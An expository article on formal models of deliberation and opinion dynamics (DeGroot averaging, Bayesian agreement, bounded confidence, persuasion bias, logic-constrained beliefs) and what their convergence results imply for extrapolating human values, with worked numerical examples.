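# Formal models of when deliberation converges, and what they imply for extrapolating values

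## What it means for deliberation to converge

Since the 1950s, mathematicians, social scientists and philosophers have built formal models of how people revise their opinions when they hear one another or learn from shared evidence. Much of this work is about when those people end up agreeing. For values, the question is whether people who reflected and talked for long enough would come to care about and approve of the same things.

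Some proposals depend on deliberation converging. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want after an idealized process of learning, thinking and growing up together, "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". If people's extrapolated wishes mostly diverge, such an AI has little to act on. Statisticians and philosophers who designed ways of pooling expert judgment relied on a milder assumption, that experts on a panel will arrive at a single figure if they keep taking one another's judgments into account.

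### What the models have in common

Nearly all the models have four parts: agents, their opinions, a pattern of who hears whom, and an update rule that determines an agent's next opinion from its current opinion and what it hears or observes.

The agents are usually a finite group, such as a committee or a whole society. Each agent has an opinion on an issue, which models represent in different ways. Grabisch and Rusinowska (2020), in *A Survey on Nonstrategic Models of Opinion Dynamics*, distinguish yes-or-no opinions from continuous ones, such as a degree of approval between 0 and 1 or the share of a budget an activity should get. Other models use a probability, a list of numbers covering several issues, or a set of sentences the agent accepts.

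*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field from the perspective of statistical physics, notes that researchers often formalize values much as they formalize opinions. It also notes that traditional models have largely left out opinions that people set out in long texts. So a theorem that represents someone's opinion on the wrongness of eating meat as 0.7 omits most of what that person would say in defence of it.

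Who hears whom is a network, with an arrow from each speaker to each listener. In the simplest models everyone hears everyone. The best-known update rule is averaging: in each round every agent moves to a weighted average of the opinions it hears, its own included. With n agents, and xᵢ(t) for agent i's opinion in round t, the rule is

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t),

where aᵢⱼ is the weight agent i puts on agent j's opinion. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights sum to 1. A table with one row of weights per agent is a trust matrix.

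*Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (Proskurnikov, Calafiore and Cao, 2019) illustrates the rule with three people. A hears nobody else, B averages A's opinion with her own, and C averages all three. Suppose they start at 20, 60 and 100. After one round they are at 20, 40 and 60, after two at 20, 30 and 40, and after three at 20, 25 and 30. B and C are converging to 20, A's starting opinion, and their own starting opinions have no effect on the result.

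Averaging is one form of what psychologists call assimilation, a move towards the opinion one hears. Other ways of updating can move people in the opposite direction on the same input. Suppose someone at +0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1 hears an argument pitched at +0.3. Under assimilation, she moves down towards +0.3. Under what *Opinion dynamics* calls directional updating, she moves up, because the argument is still in favour. Under distancing, she moves away from the speaker, though modellers usually allow this only when the two people are already far apart.

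### Priors, posteriors and Bayes' rule

Another family of models replaces averaging with probability theory. An agent's prior is the probability it gives to a claim before learning some piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines the conditional probability of a claim given some evidence as the probability of both together divided by the probability of the evidence. An agent who updates in the Bayesian way takes this conditional probability, worked out from the prior, as the new opinion. For a claim h and evidence e, Bayes' rule puts the posterior at

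P(h given e) = P(e given h) × P(h) / P(e).

Suppose two neighbours wonder whether a river is polluted. Ana's prior probability that it is polluted is 0.5, and Ben's is 0.2. A test comes back positive 80% of the time if the river is polluted and 20% of the time if it is clean. The result is positive. For Ben, the probability of a positive result was 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, of which 0.16 came from the case where the river is polluted, so his posterior is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. The same calculation raises Ana's probability to 0.8, so they are still 0.3 apart. A second, independent positive result raises Ana's to about 0.94 and Ben's to 0.8, and a third raises them to about 0.98 and 0.94. The gap eventually closes because both neighbours trust the test to the same degree. If Ben had thought the test worthless, he would have stayed at 0.2.

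Grabisch and Rusinowska distinguish the two families by subject matter. In their scheme, Bayesian models concern an unknown fact, such as the weight of an ox, while non-Bayesian models concern matters with no such fact, such as social and ethical issues. The division is less clear in practice, since modellers have applied averaging to matters of fact from early on. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) opens with experts estimating the world's population in 2020. The averaging rule works the same way whether or not there is a right answer, so it is easy to apply to values, but nothing in it moves the group's opinions towards a right answer when there is one.

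### Origins

J. R. P. French published the averaging model in 1956 to explain what researchers had observed in real groups, and Frank Harary worked out more of its mathematics in 1959. In the mid-1970s, the statistician Morris DeGroot and the philosopher Keith Lehrer independently developed a general version as a method for experts to reach rational agreement. The model is usually named after DeGroot because of his 1974 paper. Hegselmann and Krause recount that the psychologist Robert Abelson had already observed in 1964 that a very broad class of models ends in universal agreement. He wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the two opposed camps that studies of divided communities had found.

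The Bayesian line of work began separately, with *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976). Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

One answer to Abelson came in 1997, when Ulrich Krause let the weights depend on the opinions themselves, so that each agent averages only the opinions within a certain distance of its own. Hegselmann and Krause describe this as the first nonlinear model in the tradition that began with French. The field's most powerful mathematical tools do not apply to it, so they turned largely to computer simulation to find out how the model behaves.

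### Four things called convergence

"Converge" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a result about one of them often gets read as a result about another.

Settling means that each agent's opinion stops changing, whether or not the agents agree. Agreement, or consensus, means that all agents end with the same opinion. Accuracy means that the opinion reached is true, where there is a truth. Start-independence means that the agents' final opinions do not depend on their starting opinions. Each can occur without the other three. In the invented cases below, people guess the weight of an ox that weighs 600 kg.

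| Case | Settling | Agreement | Accuracy | Start-independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says 500 and Ben says 800, and neither ever changes. | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ana and Ben both begin at 610, and both raise their guess by 10 every day. | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ana begins at 600 and listens to nobody; Ben and Cal, at 500 and 800, each copy the other's last guess every day. | No | No | Yes, for Ana | No |
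| Whatever they thought at first, Ana and Ben each repeat their own newspaper's figure; the two papers print different wrong figures, and new ones every day. | No | No | No | Yes |

Ben and Cal's endless swapping is less contrived than it looks, because averaging itself can produce it. Proskurnikov and colleagues point out that if the pattern of who listens to whom is periodic, opinions oscillate forever from almost every starting point. They also explain why two groups that don't listen to each other will not generally agree, since each group's opinions evolve independently.

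The theorems mostly combine different meanings of convergence. Hegselmann and Krause define consensus as every agent's opinion approaching the same fixed number as time goes to infinity, so a group that reaches consensus has also settled. Their result for averaging with fixed weights gives conditions under which the group reaches a consensus from every starting point, but which consensus it reaches depends on the agents' initial opinions. If the group would have agreed on something quite different had a few members been in another mood on the first day, it has still reached consensus, but that consensus is a poor guide to what its members would want on reflection.

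Accuracy is the most demanding of the four if it holds for everyone and from every starting point, because agreement, settling and start-independence then follow, provided the truth doesn't change. The other three don't guarantee accuracy, even together. People who all defer to the same mistaken almanac will settle and agree on a falsehood wherever they start.

Agreement also comes in degrees, which are hard to measure. *Opinion dynamics* notes that societal consensus in practice means that most people hold almost the same opinion, and that there is no unique measure of "most consensual" once people may abstain. Suppose one town splits 80 to 20 for and against a bypass, while another has 60 in favour and 40 undecided. The first has the larger majority, but nobody in the second is opposed, so either could be considered closer to consensus.

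### One person and many people

Deliberation can also fail to converge when one person reflects alone. She may never reach a stable view, or may reach one that depends on which book she happened to read first. The other three senses of convergence still apply to a single person, though agreement does not.

Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable one person's extrapolated wishes are and "muddle" for how far they contradict themselves. He reserves "coherence" for strong agreement between many people whose wishes are neither spread nor muddled on the point at issue. His example of spread is a person who has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. Before introducing the term, he describes a hunter-gatherer named Fred who would need years of education before he could say how an AI should be designed. Yudkowsky writes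 that versions of Fred living through different branches of history would probably design different AIs, so deliberation can fail to converge even for one person.

Convergence within individuals does not guarantee convergence across a group, or the reverse. Two people can disagree even if further reflection would change neither of their views. A committee can also agree on a position that every member would drop after thinking about it alone for a week.

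Most of the mathematics concerns groups and explains rather little about solitary thought. An agent who follows the averaging rule and hears only itself never changes its opinion. *Opinion dynamics* observes that, of its three basic mechanisms, only directional updating would change a person's opinion when they heard it again as a message, and it would always push them further in the direction they already leaned. Modellers who want to allow for private reconsideration typically add noise, for instance by letting an agent occasionally jump to a random opinion. That may be reasonable when the aim is to reproduce survey results, but it is a strange way to represent someone thinking a question through, and philosophers' models of individual reflection look quite different.

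### Proofs, simulations and experiments

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show that any real group meets them. Most convergence proofs also concern the limit as time goes to infinity. How fast a group converges is a separate question, and possibly the more important one for people with finite lives.

Simulation may be the best option for nonlinear models, but it can miss what happens at parameter values nobody ran. *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (Hegselmann 2023) reports that Hegselmann and Krause missed a crucial feature of their own model this way. In the model, agents take account only of opinions within a certain distance of their own, called the confidence bound. As the bound grows, the group's behaviour goes through transitions that are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic", and in the most dramatic cases a consensus breaks down when agents become more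 open to one another. The 2002 simulations had suggested that the behaviour changes smoothly. For the starting distributions Hegselmann analysed, only finitely many values of the bound make any difference, and an algorithm can list them all. The algorithm needs exact fractions, because a rounding error can change whether one agent counts another's opinion.

A more general worry is that simulated agents may tell us little about real ones. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* argues that the results of recent simulations of scientific communities do not warrant conclusions about actual inquiry, and that claiming only that they show how something could possibly happen does not help much. If the results were shown to survive changes to the model, the paper holds, such simulations could count as evidence for philosophical and historical hypotheses.

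An experiment shows how particular people revised their opinions in a particular setting, and its results can contradict a model that seemed plausible. Psychologists have found that members of a deliberating group tend to move together towards a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. If everyone gave equal weight to everyone's opinion, the group's mean would not have moved. But experimenters observe only the opinions people express. Solomon Asch's conformity studies, which Grabisch and Rusinowska cite, showed that people may voice judgments they disagree with in order to match a majority, so a group that ends in unanimity may include several people who have not changed their minds.

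## What is proved about repeated averaging

Grabisch and Rusinowska put the success of the averaging model down to its simplicity and to how completely mathematicians understand its convergence. If x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions in round t and T is the trust matrix, the DeGroot model is

x(t+1) = T x(t).

The opinions after t rounds are therefore Tᵗ x(0), which means applying T to the starting opinions t times. The weights in T never change, so an agent gives a neighbour's opinion the same weight in every round, even if the neighbour has proved unreliable. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, suggests that the rule may also describe how people's tastes change.

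Suppose three trustees of a charity, Ana, Ben and Cal, disagree about what share of next year's budget to spend abroad. Ana says 0, Ben says 0.4 and Cal says 1. Ana gives half her weight to herself and half to Ben, and Cal gives half to himself and half to Ben. Ben gives half to himself and a quarter to each of the others. The rows of T, in the order Ana, Ben, Cal, are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). In the first round Ana moves to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and Ben to 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.45.

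| Round | Ana | Ben | Cal | Gap between Ana and Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3875 | 0.45 | 0.5125 | 0.125 |

All three are approaching 0.45. Ana and Cal never listen to each other, but both listen to Ben, and he listens to both.

### Why opinions stay in range and the gap closes

Averaging never takes anyone outside the range of the starting opinions. Let m be the lowest opinion in some round. An agent's next opinion is a weighted sum of the current opinions. Replacing every opinion in that sum with m cannot raise it, and because the weights sum to 1, the result is exactly m. So nobody's next opinion is below m. The same argument with the highest opinion shows that nobody goes above it, and both bounds hold in every round.

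This rules out much of what people hope for from deliberation. Under repeated averaging, people who start in agreement never change their views. If the trustees had started at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, averaging could never take them to 0.6, even if an argument for 0.6 would have convinced all three.

For the group to agree, the range also has to shrink to a single point. It is guaranteed to do so if the trust matrix is both strongly connected and aperiodic. The matrix is strongly connected if everyone hears everyone else, directly or through a chain of other people. A loop is a chain of listening that leads from a person back to herself, and the matrix is aperiodic if the lengths of its loops have no common divisor above 1. Someone who gives weight to her own opinion forms a loop of length 1, so one such person is enough to make a strongly connected group aperiodic.

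If both conditions hold, then after some number of rounds k, everyone's opinion includes a share of everyone's starting opinion. For the trustees k is 2, because the rows of T² are (0.375, 0.5, 0.125), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.125, 0.5, 0.375). Let c be the smallest entry in Tᵏ, here 0.125. After k rounds, even the agent with the highest opinion gives a weight of at least c to the lowest starting opinion, so the top of the range falls by at least c times the range's width. The bottom likewise rises by at least that much. The new range is therefore at most 1 − 2c times as wide as the old one. The same bound applies to every further k rounds, so the range shrinks toward zero. For the trustees, this guarantees only that the range loses a quarter of its width every two rounds, though it actually loses three quarters.

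### What goes wrong without each condition

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) ask when repeated averaging leads a large society to the truth. They first have to establish when beliefs converge at all. In their simplest example of non-convergence, two people copy each other, so the weight matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). If their beliefs differ at the start, they swap them forever. The pair is strongly connected, but beliefs can fail to converge because its only loop has length 2.

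A group's opinions can avoid cycling forever even if nobody gives any weight to their own opinion. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, the first of three people splits her weight between the other two, the second copies the first, and the third copies the second. This network has loops of lengths 2 and 3, and the group reaches a consensus. If the third person copies the first instead, every loop has an even length, and the group's opinions may cycle forever.

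This kind of oscillation requires everyone to update at the same moment. Weber, Theisen and Motsch (2019), in *Deterministic versus stochastic consensus dynamics on graphs*, study a continuous-time version in which each agent's opinion moves towards the opinions it hears, at a speed proportional to its distance from them. Opinions in this version always settle, whatever the network.

Without strong connection, opinions can settle and still differ. A group is closed if its members give no weight to anyone outside it, and minimal if it contains no smaller closed group. Golub and Jackson show that when opinions settle, each minimal closed group reaches its own consensus, and everyone else ends at a weighted average of those consensuses. For example, one closed pair might settle at 0.2 and another at 0.8. Eve, who belongs to neither pair, gives half her weight to herself, three eighths to the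 first pair and one eighth to the second. She ends at 0.35 wherever she starts.

The exact condition for agreement is weaker than strong connection. Proskurnikov and colleagues state a theorem that, with fixed weights, a group reaches consensus from every starting point if and only if it has exactly one minimal closed group and that group is aperiodic. Everyone then converges to the opinion the closed group reaches. The closed group can be a single person who listens to nobody, as in their example where B and C converge to A's starting opinion. A proof that a group will agree is therefore not evidence that its members have deliberated in any ordinary sense.

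Weber and colleagues find that having exactly one such group is also the condition for consensus in continuous time and when interactions happen at random. In the random version, if the condition fails, opinions may never settle at all.

### Whose opinion counts, and for how much

When a group reaches consensus, the result is a weighted average of the starting opinions:

consensus = s₁x₁(0) + s₂x₂(0) + … + sₙxₙ(0).

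The numbers s₁ to sₙ are the influence weights, and they sum to 1. Wolitzky derives them from the fact that the group reaches the same consensus whether one starts counting at round 0 or round 1. The weights must therefore give the same total when applied to x(0) and to T x(0), for any starting opinions, so s = sT. This means that a person's influence is the sum of the trust people place in her, with each person's trust multiplied by that person's influence.

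For Ana this gives s(Ana) = 0.5 × s(Ana) + 0.25 × s(Ben), so she has half of Ben's influence, as does Cal. Since the three weights sum to 1, they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the consensus is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.45. If Ben had started at 0.8 instead of 0.4, the trustees would have agreed on 0.65.

Wolitzky notes that everyone has equal influence exactly when the columns of T sum to 1 as well as the rows, so that each person receives as much trust in total as they give. The trustees' columns sum to 0.75, 1.5 and 0.75. But column sums can be a poor guide to how much influence someone has. Golub and Jackson describe a long line of people in which each gives most of their weight to the person in front and the rest to the person behind, while the first person gives most of his to himself. If "most" means 0.9, the first person has about 89% of the influence however long the line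 is, and everyone else has a ninth of the influence of the person in front of them. Only one other person listens to the first person directly, and his views reach the rest through the people between them.

### How fast the group agrees

Speed depends on the eigenvalues of T. A number λ is an eigenvalue if there is some pattern of opinions that one round of averaging simply multiplies by λ. The largest eigenvalue is 1, and its pattern is complete agreement, which averaging leaves as it is. The trustees' other eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0. The pattern for 0.5 is (1, 0, −1), with Ana and Cal equally far from the middle on opposite sides, and one round turns it into (0.5, 0, −0.5). The pattern for 0 is (1, −1, 1), which one round wipes out. The trustees' starting opinions combine all three patterns:

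(0, 0.4, 1) = 0.45 × (1, 1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, 0, −1) + 0.05 × (1, −1, 1).

From the first round on, the opinions consist of the consensus plus a disagreement between Ana and Cal that halves every round. After ten rounds, Ana and Cal are less than 0.001 apart.

More generally, Grabisch and Rusinowska give a bound for strongly connected, aperiodic groups: everyone's distance from the consensus in round t is at most a constant times |λ₂|ᵗ, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value. An absolute value close to 1 means slow convergence, and Golub and Jackson report that it typically comes from insularity. Suppose a society has two equal halves, and everyone gives 95% of their weight to their own half and 5% to the other, spread evenly within each. The difference between the halves shrinks by 10% each round and halves in about seven rounds. If people give 99.9% of their weight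 to their own half, halving the difference takes about 350 rounds. By the theorem, this second society still reaches consensus, and it wouldn't if the figure were 100%, but the two cases would look almost the same for the first few dozen rounds.

### When the consensus is accurate

For questions that have a true answer, Golub and Jackson assume that each person starts with the truth plus a random error. The errors are independent, average zero, and have at least some minimum variance, so nobody starts out almost perfectly informed. Golub and Jackson call growing groups wise if, for any margin around the truth, however small, the probability that everyone's final opinion falls within it approaches 1 as the group grows. They prove that the groups are wise if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero as the group grows.

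The argument is short for a group that reaches consensus. The error in the consensus is a weighted sum of the individual errors. If each individual error has variance v, the consensus has error variance

v × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

Since the weights sum to 1, this is at most v times the largest weight, so it goes to zero if the largest weight does. If one person keeps an influence weight of 0.3 however large the group becomes, her error alone contributes 0.09v, and adding more people does not reduce that contribution.

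A network can also fail this condition without extreme deference. When listening is mutual and everyone gives equal weight to all their neighbours, influence is proportional to the number of neighbours. Suppose each ordinary person has ten ordinary neighbours and also knows one celebrity, who listens to all of them equally in return. The celebrity has a twelfth of the total influence however large the network is, so the network never becomes wise. Golub and Jackson prove that wisdom also fails whenever a small group gets at least some fixed share of everyone's attention, even indirectly.

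They also give two conditions that are enough for accuracy together, but not separately. No small group may receive vastly more weight from the rest of society than it gives back, and no small group may direct nearly all its attention to a narrow circle. The long line of people satisfies the first condition, since nobody in it gets much more direct trust than they give, but it violates the second.

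A quick consensus is no more likely to be accurate than a slow one. If everyone copies the same person, they agree after one round and share that person's error. If everyone gives almost all the weight to their own opinion and spreads the rest evenly over the group, they may take thousands of rounds to agree, but a large group will end up close to the truth.

The result leans heavily on the independence of the errors. Suppose instead that any two people's errors have correlation ρ, perhaps because they read the same newspapers. The error variance of the consensus is then

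v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)),

and spreading influence more widely shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.2 and equal influence, a hundred people have an error variance of 0.208v and a million have just over 0.2v. Even a huge crowd keeps a fifth of one person's error variance, so it does no better than five people with independent errors. A bias that everyone shares is worse still, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. If everyone starts 10 kg too high on average, so does the consensus.

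### Lehrer and Wagner on rational consensus

In *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981), Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner went further and argued that a group's members ought rationally to accept the consensus that averaging produces. They had in mind people who have already shared their evidence and arguments and would not be moved by further discussion, but who still have some respect for one another's judgment.

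They argue that giving weight to someone's judgment means thinking it is informative about the question. If Ana gives Ben's judgment a weight of 0.5 but keeps her own judgment at 0, she is acting as though she gave his no weight, which is inconsistent with her assessment of him. So she should move to 0.2. Ben is now at 0.45 and she still respects him, so by the same reasoning she should move again. This reasoning applies until no disagreement is left.

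The second round of averaging is harder to justify than the first. Ben's 0.45 already includes some of Ana's starting opinion, so averaging again with the same weights counts some information twice. Golub and Jackson describe a statistical justification for the first round. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each opinion should get a weight proportional to its precision (one divided by its variance). That justification doesn't carry over to later rounds.

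A more basic objection is that the weights themselves need justification. The convergence theorem holds whether Ana and Cal trust Ben because he knows the accounts or for an irrelevant reason, such as his height. The weights also strongly affect the result. Weber and colleagues observe that, in their continuous-time model, someone who controls the network could bring a group to any opinion within the range of its starting opinions. If every figure between 0 and 1 is the consensus under some set of weights, calling 0.45 rational requires a reason to prefer the trustees' actual weights to the others. The trustees may well disagree about that too, and settling it by weighing their views on who is trustworthy would require a further set of weights.

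Lehrer and Wagner replied that the members themselves should set the weights by assessing one another's reliability honestly and disinterestedly, based on everything they know. To address the regress, they proposed averaging the weights too. Ana gives herself a weight of 0.5, Ben gives her 0.25 and Cal gives her 0. If the trustees use the same trust matrix to judge who is a good judge of people, one round of averaging changes these figures to 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, and further rounds bring all three to 0.25. The group ends up agreeing on everyone's weight, and these agreed weights are the influence weights, so applying them to the starting opinions gives 0.45 again. Lehrer and Wagner also allowed the weights to differ from one level of assessment to the next, and the group still converges as long as its members' respect for one another doesn't dwindle too quickly.

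This solves the regress mathematically, because the levels of assessment converge and nobody has to find a last one. It doesn't show that the agreed weights match anyone's actual reliability. One way to connect the two is to give more weight to people who have been close to the truth in the past, as agents do in the model in Eger (2013), *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics*. This requires past questions whose answers became known. Without such a check, the range property applies to the weights as it does to the opinions. If none of the three trustees, Cal included, had given Cal a weight above 0.1, averaging could not raise his final weight above 0.1, even if he were the only one who had read the accounts.

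## What is proved about averaging on several issues at once

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, studied people who average their opinions on each issue separately, using the same weights for every issue. They showed that as the group approaches agreement, its remaining disagreements line up, until a single "left-right" spectrum describes everyone's position on every issue.

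### Persuasion bias

DeMarzo and colleagues model the double counting that makes later rounds of averaging hard to justify. Each person has a noisy estimate of some unknown quantity and correctly weights the first reports she hears by their precision. In later rounds people report their updated opinions, and she combines these with the same weights, as if they contained only new information. DeMarzo and colleagues use the term "persuasion bias" for this failure to allow for repetition. Because of it, people who start with a sensible statistical procedure end up following the DeGroot rule.

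Suppose Dora exchanges views with ten colleagues who never talk to one another, and all eleven have equally precise estimates. In the first round, Dora gives each estimate, including her own, a weight of 1/11, which is the best anyone could do with that information. Each colleague averages his own estimate with Dora's. In the second round, Dora mistakenly treats the ten colleagues' reports as new evidence, even though half of each report is her own first estimate. Her first estimate therefore goes from 9% of her opinion after the first round to 46% after the second.

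In the long run, Dora's influence weight is 11/31, or about 35%, while each colleague's is about 6%. The consensus is about as accurate as an average of six independent estimates, although the group had eleven. If Dora had kept her first-round average and her colleagues had adopted it, the group would have made full use of all eleven estimates by the second round.

Dora's extra influence comes entirely from her connections, since her estimate was no better than anyone else's. The mistake is also hard to avoid in a more complex network, because to correct for repetition, a listener would have to know who had talked to whom, and in what order, along every chain that reaches the listener.

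### How disagreement collapses onto one line

The three trustees, with the same trust matrix as before, now have to settle a second question, the share of board meetings to hold online. Ana says 0.8, Ben says 0.2 and Cal says 0. Their influence weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give a consensus of 0.3. The table lists how far each trustee is from the eventual consensus on each issue, in the order Ana, Ben, Cal.

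| Round | Spending abroad | Online meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45, −0.05, 0.55 | 0.5, −0.1, −0.3 |
| 1 | −0.25, 0, 0.25 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.125, 0, 0.125 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 |

At the start, Ben is closer to Ana on spending and closer to Cal on meetings. After one round, Ana and Cal are at opposite ends on both issues, with Ben exactly in the middle. Each trustee's deviation from the consensus on meetings is now −0.8 times their deviation on spending.

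This happens because the patterns of disagreement and the speeds at which they shrink depend only on the trust matrix. The starting disagreements on spending and meetings combine the same two patterns in different amounts. The disagreement on spending is −0.5 × (1, 0, −1) + 0.05 × (1, −1, 1), and the disagreement on meetings is 0.4 × (1, 0, −1) + 0.1 × (1, −1, 1). On both issues, each round halves the first pattern and eliminates the second.

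For a larger group, list the eigenvalues below 1 in order of absolute value as λ₂, λ₃ and so on, with patterns v₂, v₃ and so on. If the starting opinions can be written as a combination of such patterns, person i's distance from the consensus on issue j after t rounds is

c₂ⱼ λ₂ᵗ v₂(i) + c₃ⱼ λ₃ᵗ v₃(i) + …,

where c₂ⱼ is the amount of pattern v₂ in the starting opinions on issue j. Every term shrinks, but if λ₂ is larger in absolute value than the rest, its term shrinks most slowly and eventually dominates. What remains is a product of λ₂ᵗ, one number for the issue and one number for the person. The person's number, v₂(i), is her place on the spectrum, and it is the same for every issue. On a graph with one axis per issue and one point per person, the points approach a straight line through the consensus while they close in on it.

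The trustees reach the line in one round because their third eigenvalue is zero. In general, opinions approach the line gradually. If each trustee halved the weight given to the others and put the rest on their own opinion, the second and third eigenvalues would be 0.75 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 and 0. Ben's distance from the consensus on meetings would start at 25% of half the gap between Ana and Cal. That ratio would fall by a third each round, reaching about 3% after five rounds.

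### When the line does not appear

The argument needs λ₂ to be strictly larger in absolute value than every later eigenvalue. If each trustee gave half their weight to themselves and a quarter to each of the others, λ₂ and λ₃ would both be 0.25. Every disagreement would then shrink to a quarter of its size each round, and the trustees' relative positions on each issue would not change. A line appears only if the network makes some disagreements last longer than others.

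λ₂ must also be a real number. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs with equal absolute values, so neither member of a pair can dominate. For instance, suppose each trustee gives half their weight to themselves and half to one other, with Ana listening to Ben, Ben to Cal and Cal to Ana. After three rounds the disagreement on every issue is an eighth of its original size and exactly reversed, so whoever was highest is now lowest. The group still reaches consensus, but its disagreements on two issues stay as different in shape as they were at the start.

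The starting opinions on an issue also have to contain some of the slowest pattern. If Ana and Cal start with the same opinion on a third issue and only Ben differs, one round of averaging removes all the disagreement.

The assumption that people use the same weights on every issue may be the hardest to accept. If the trustees regard Ana as the expert on meetings, she might take Ben's place in the middle of the network for that issue alone. After one round, Ana, Ben and Cal would differ from the consensus on meetings by 0, 0.05 and −0.05. Ben and Cal would then be the extremes on meetings, while Ana and Cal would still be the extremes on spending.

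Even when the line appears, it may not be visible for long. In an earlier version, Zwiebel, Vayanos and DeMarzo (2001) say that opinions generally converge to a single line before they reach a consensus, so the spectrum appears while a group is still moving toward agreement. A large disagreement can stay on one line for a long time only if λ₂ is close to 1 and the later eigenvalues are well below it. The society whose two halves give each other only 5% of their weight meets this condition, since λ₂ is 0.9 and all the later eigenvalues are zero. After one round, each half is unanimous on every issue, and the only disagreement left is the slowly shrinking difference between the halves.

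### Evidence for and against

DeMarzo and colleagues apply their model to political science and marketing, and derive empirical predictions for both. Louis, Troumpounis and Tsakas (2023) tested the prediction of a single spectrum directly in *Communication and the emergence of a unidimensional world*, using an experiment in which people exchanged and updated opinions on several issues. The results matched the prediction when participants communicated over a fixed network and kept trusting the same neighbours. The experiment and accompanying simulations also indicated that opinions often become one-dimensional when the network changes over time. The structure of communication affected who ended up moderate and who ended up extreme, as one would expect if a person's place on the spectrum is v₂(i).

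In *Assessing the unidimensionality of political opinions*, however, Page (2020) analyzed a large dataset of opinions on a wide range of issues, collected just before a French presidential election, and found them "far from being unidimensional".

These findings are compatible. An experimenter can hold the network fixed and exclude outside information, so the laboratory result is good evidence that people's updating can produce the collapse when the other assumptions roughly hold. French voters hear news between conversations, and they may trust different people on taxes and on immigration. The French data count against using the theorem as a complete account of political opinion, though they don't refute it. They also don't show that persuasion bias is absent, because a network whose second and third eigenvalues are close would leave opinions spread over several dimensions for a long time.

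### Issues linked by logic

A rival explanation for opinions that line up is that people see the issues as connected. The political scientist Philip Converse defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes held together by some kind of constraint. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2016), in *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints*, added such constraints to a model of social influence. Their rule is

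X(k+1) = A W X(k) Cᵀ + (I − A) X(0).

Each row of X is a person, each column is a statement, and each entry is a degree of certainty from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). W is the trust matrix, and A records how open each person is to influence. If everyone is fully open, A equals the identity matrix I and the last term disappears. The new matrix, C, has one row per statement (Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped). If the second statement's row is (0.8, 0, 0.2), a person first averages the opinions she hears, and then her certainty about that statement becomes 0.8 times her certainty about the first plus 0.2 times her certainty about the third. If C = I, the statements are independent, and if A = I as well, the rule reduces to DeGroot's.

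Friedkin and colleagues illustrate the model with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That February, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Saddam Hussein had a stockpile of weapons of mass destruction. On their reading, his speech tied two other claims to this one: that the weapons were a real and present danger, and that a preemptive invasion would be a just war. They represent this by setting every row of C to (1, 0, 0), so that certainty about the stockpile determines certainty about the other two claims.

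Without these links, their simulated population agrees that the stockpile exists, is almost maximally uncertain about the danger, and agrees that an invasion would be unjust. With the links, it agrees that the stockpile exists, that it is a danger, and that an invasion would be just. If the stockpile then turns out not to exist, certainty about all three claims falls. Friedkin and colleagues compare this with US opinion polls, in which support for the invasion surged after it began, but a strong majority later said the war had rested on incorrect assumptions.

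The polls fit this account, but they are weak evidence for the mechanism, because Friedkin and colleagues took C from Powell's speech rather than estimating it from people's beliefs, and because the start of a war can raise support for other reasons. They note that one could use the model to infer a population's logic from how its beliefs change. The matrix also imposes a stronger relation than the logic it represents. "If there is a stockpile, the war is just" leaves open whether the war would be just without one, whereas the row (1, 0, 0) makes the two certainties rise and fall together.

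When issues are linked, averaging can move a group outside the range of its starting opinions on an issue, which plain averaging cannot do. In another illustration, six policymakers start nearly certain that an invasion would be unjust, with certainties between 0.04 and 0.16 that it would be just. Three of them accept Powell's links, while the other three treat the justice of the war as a separate question. Five of the six put 80% of their weight on the remaining member, who accepts the links. The group quickly agrees that all three statements are true, and under the averaging rule their certainty approaches 0.94. Their view on the moral question changes because averaging across issues extends their confidence about the stockpile to the justice of the war.

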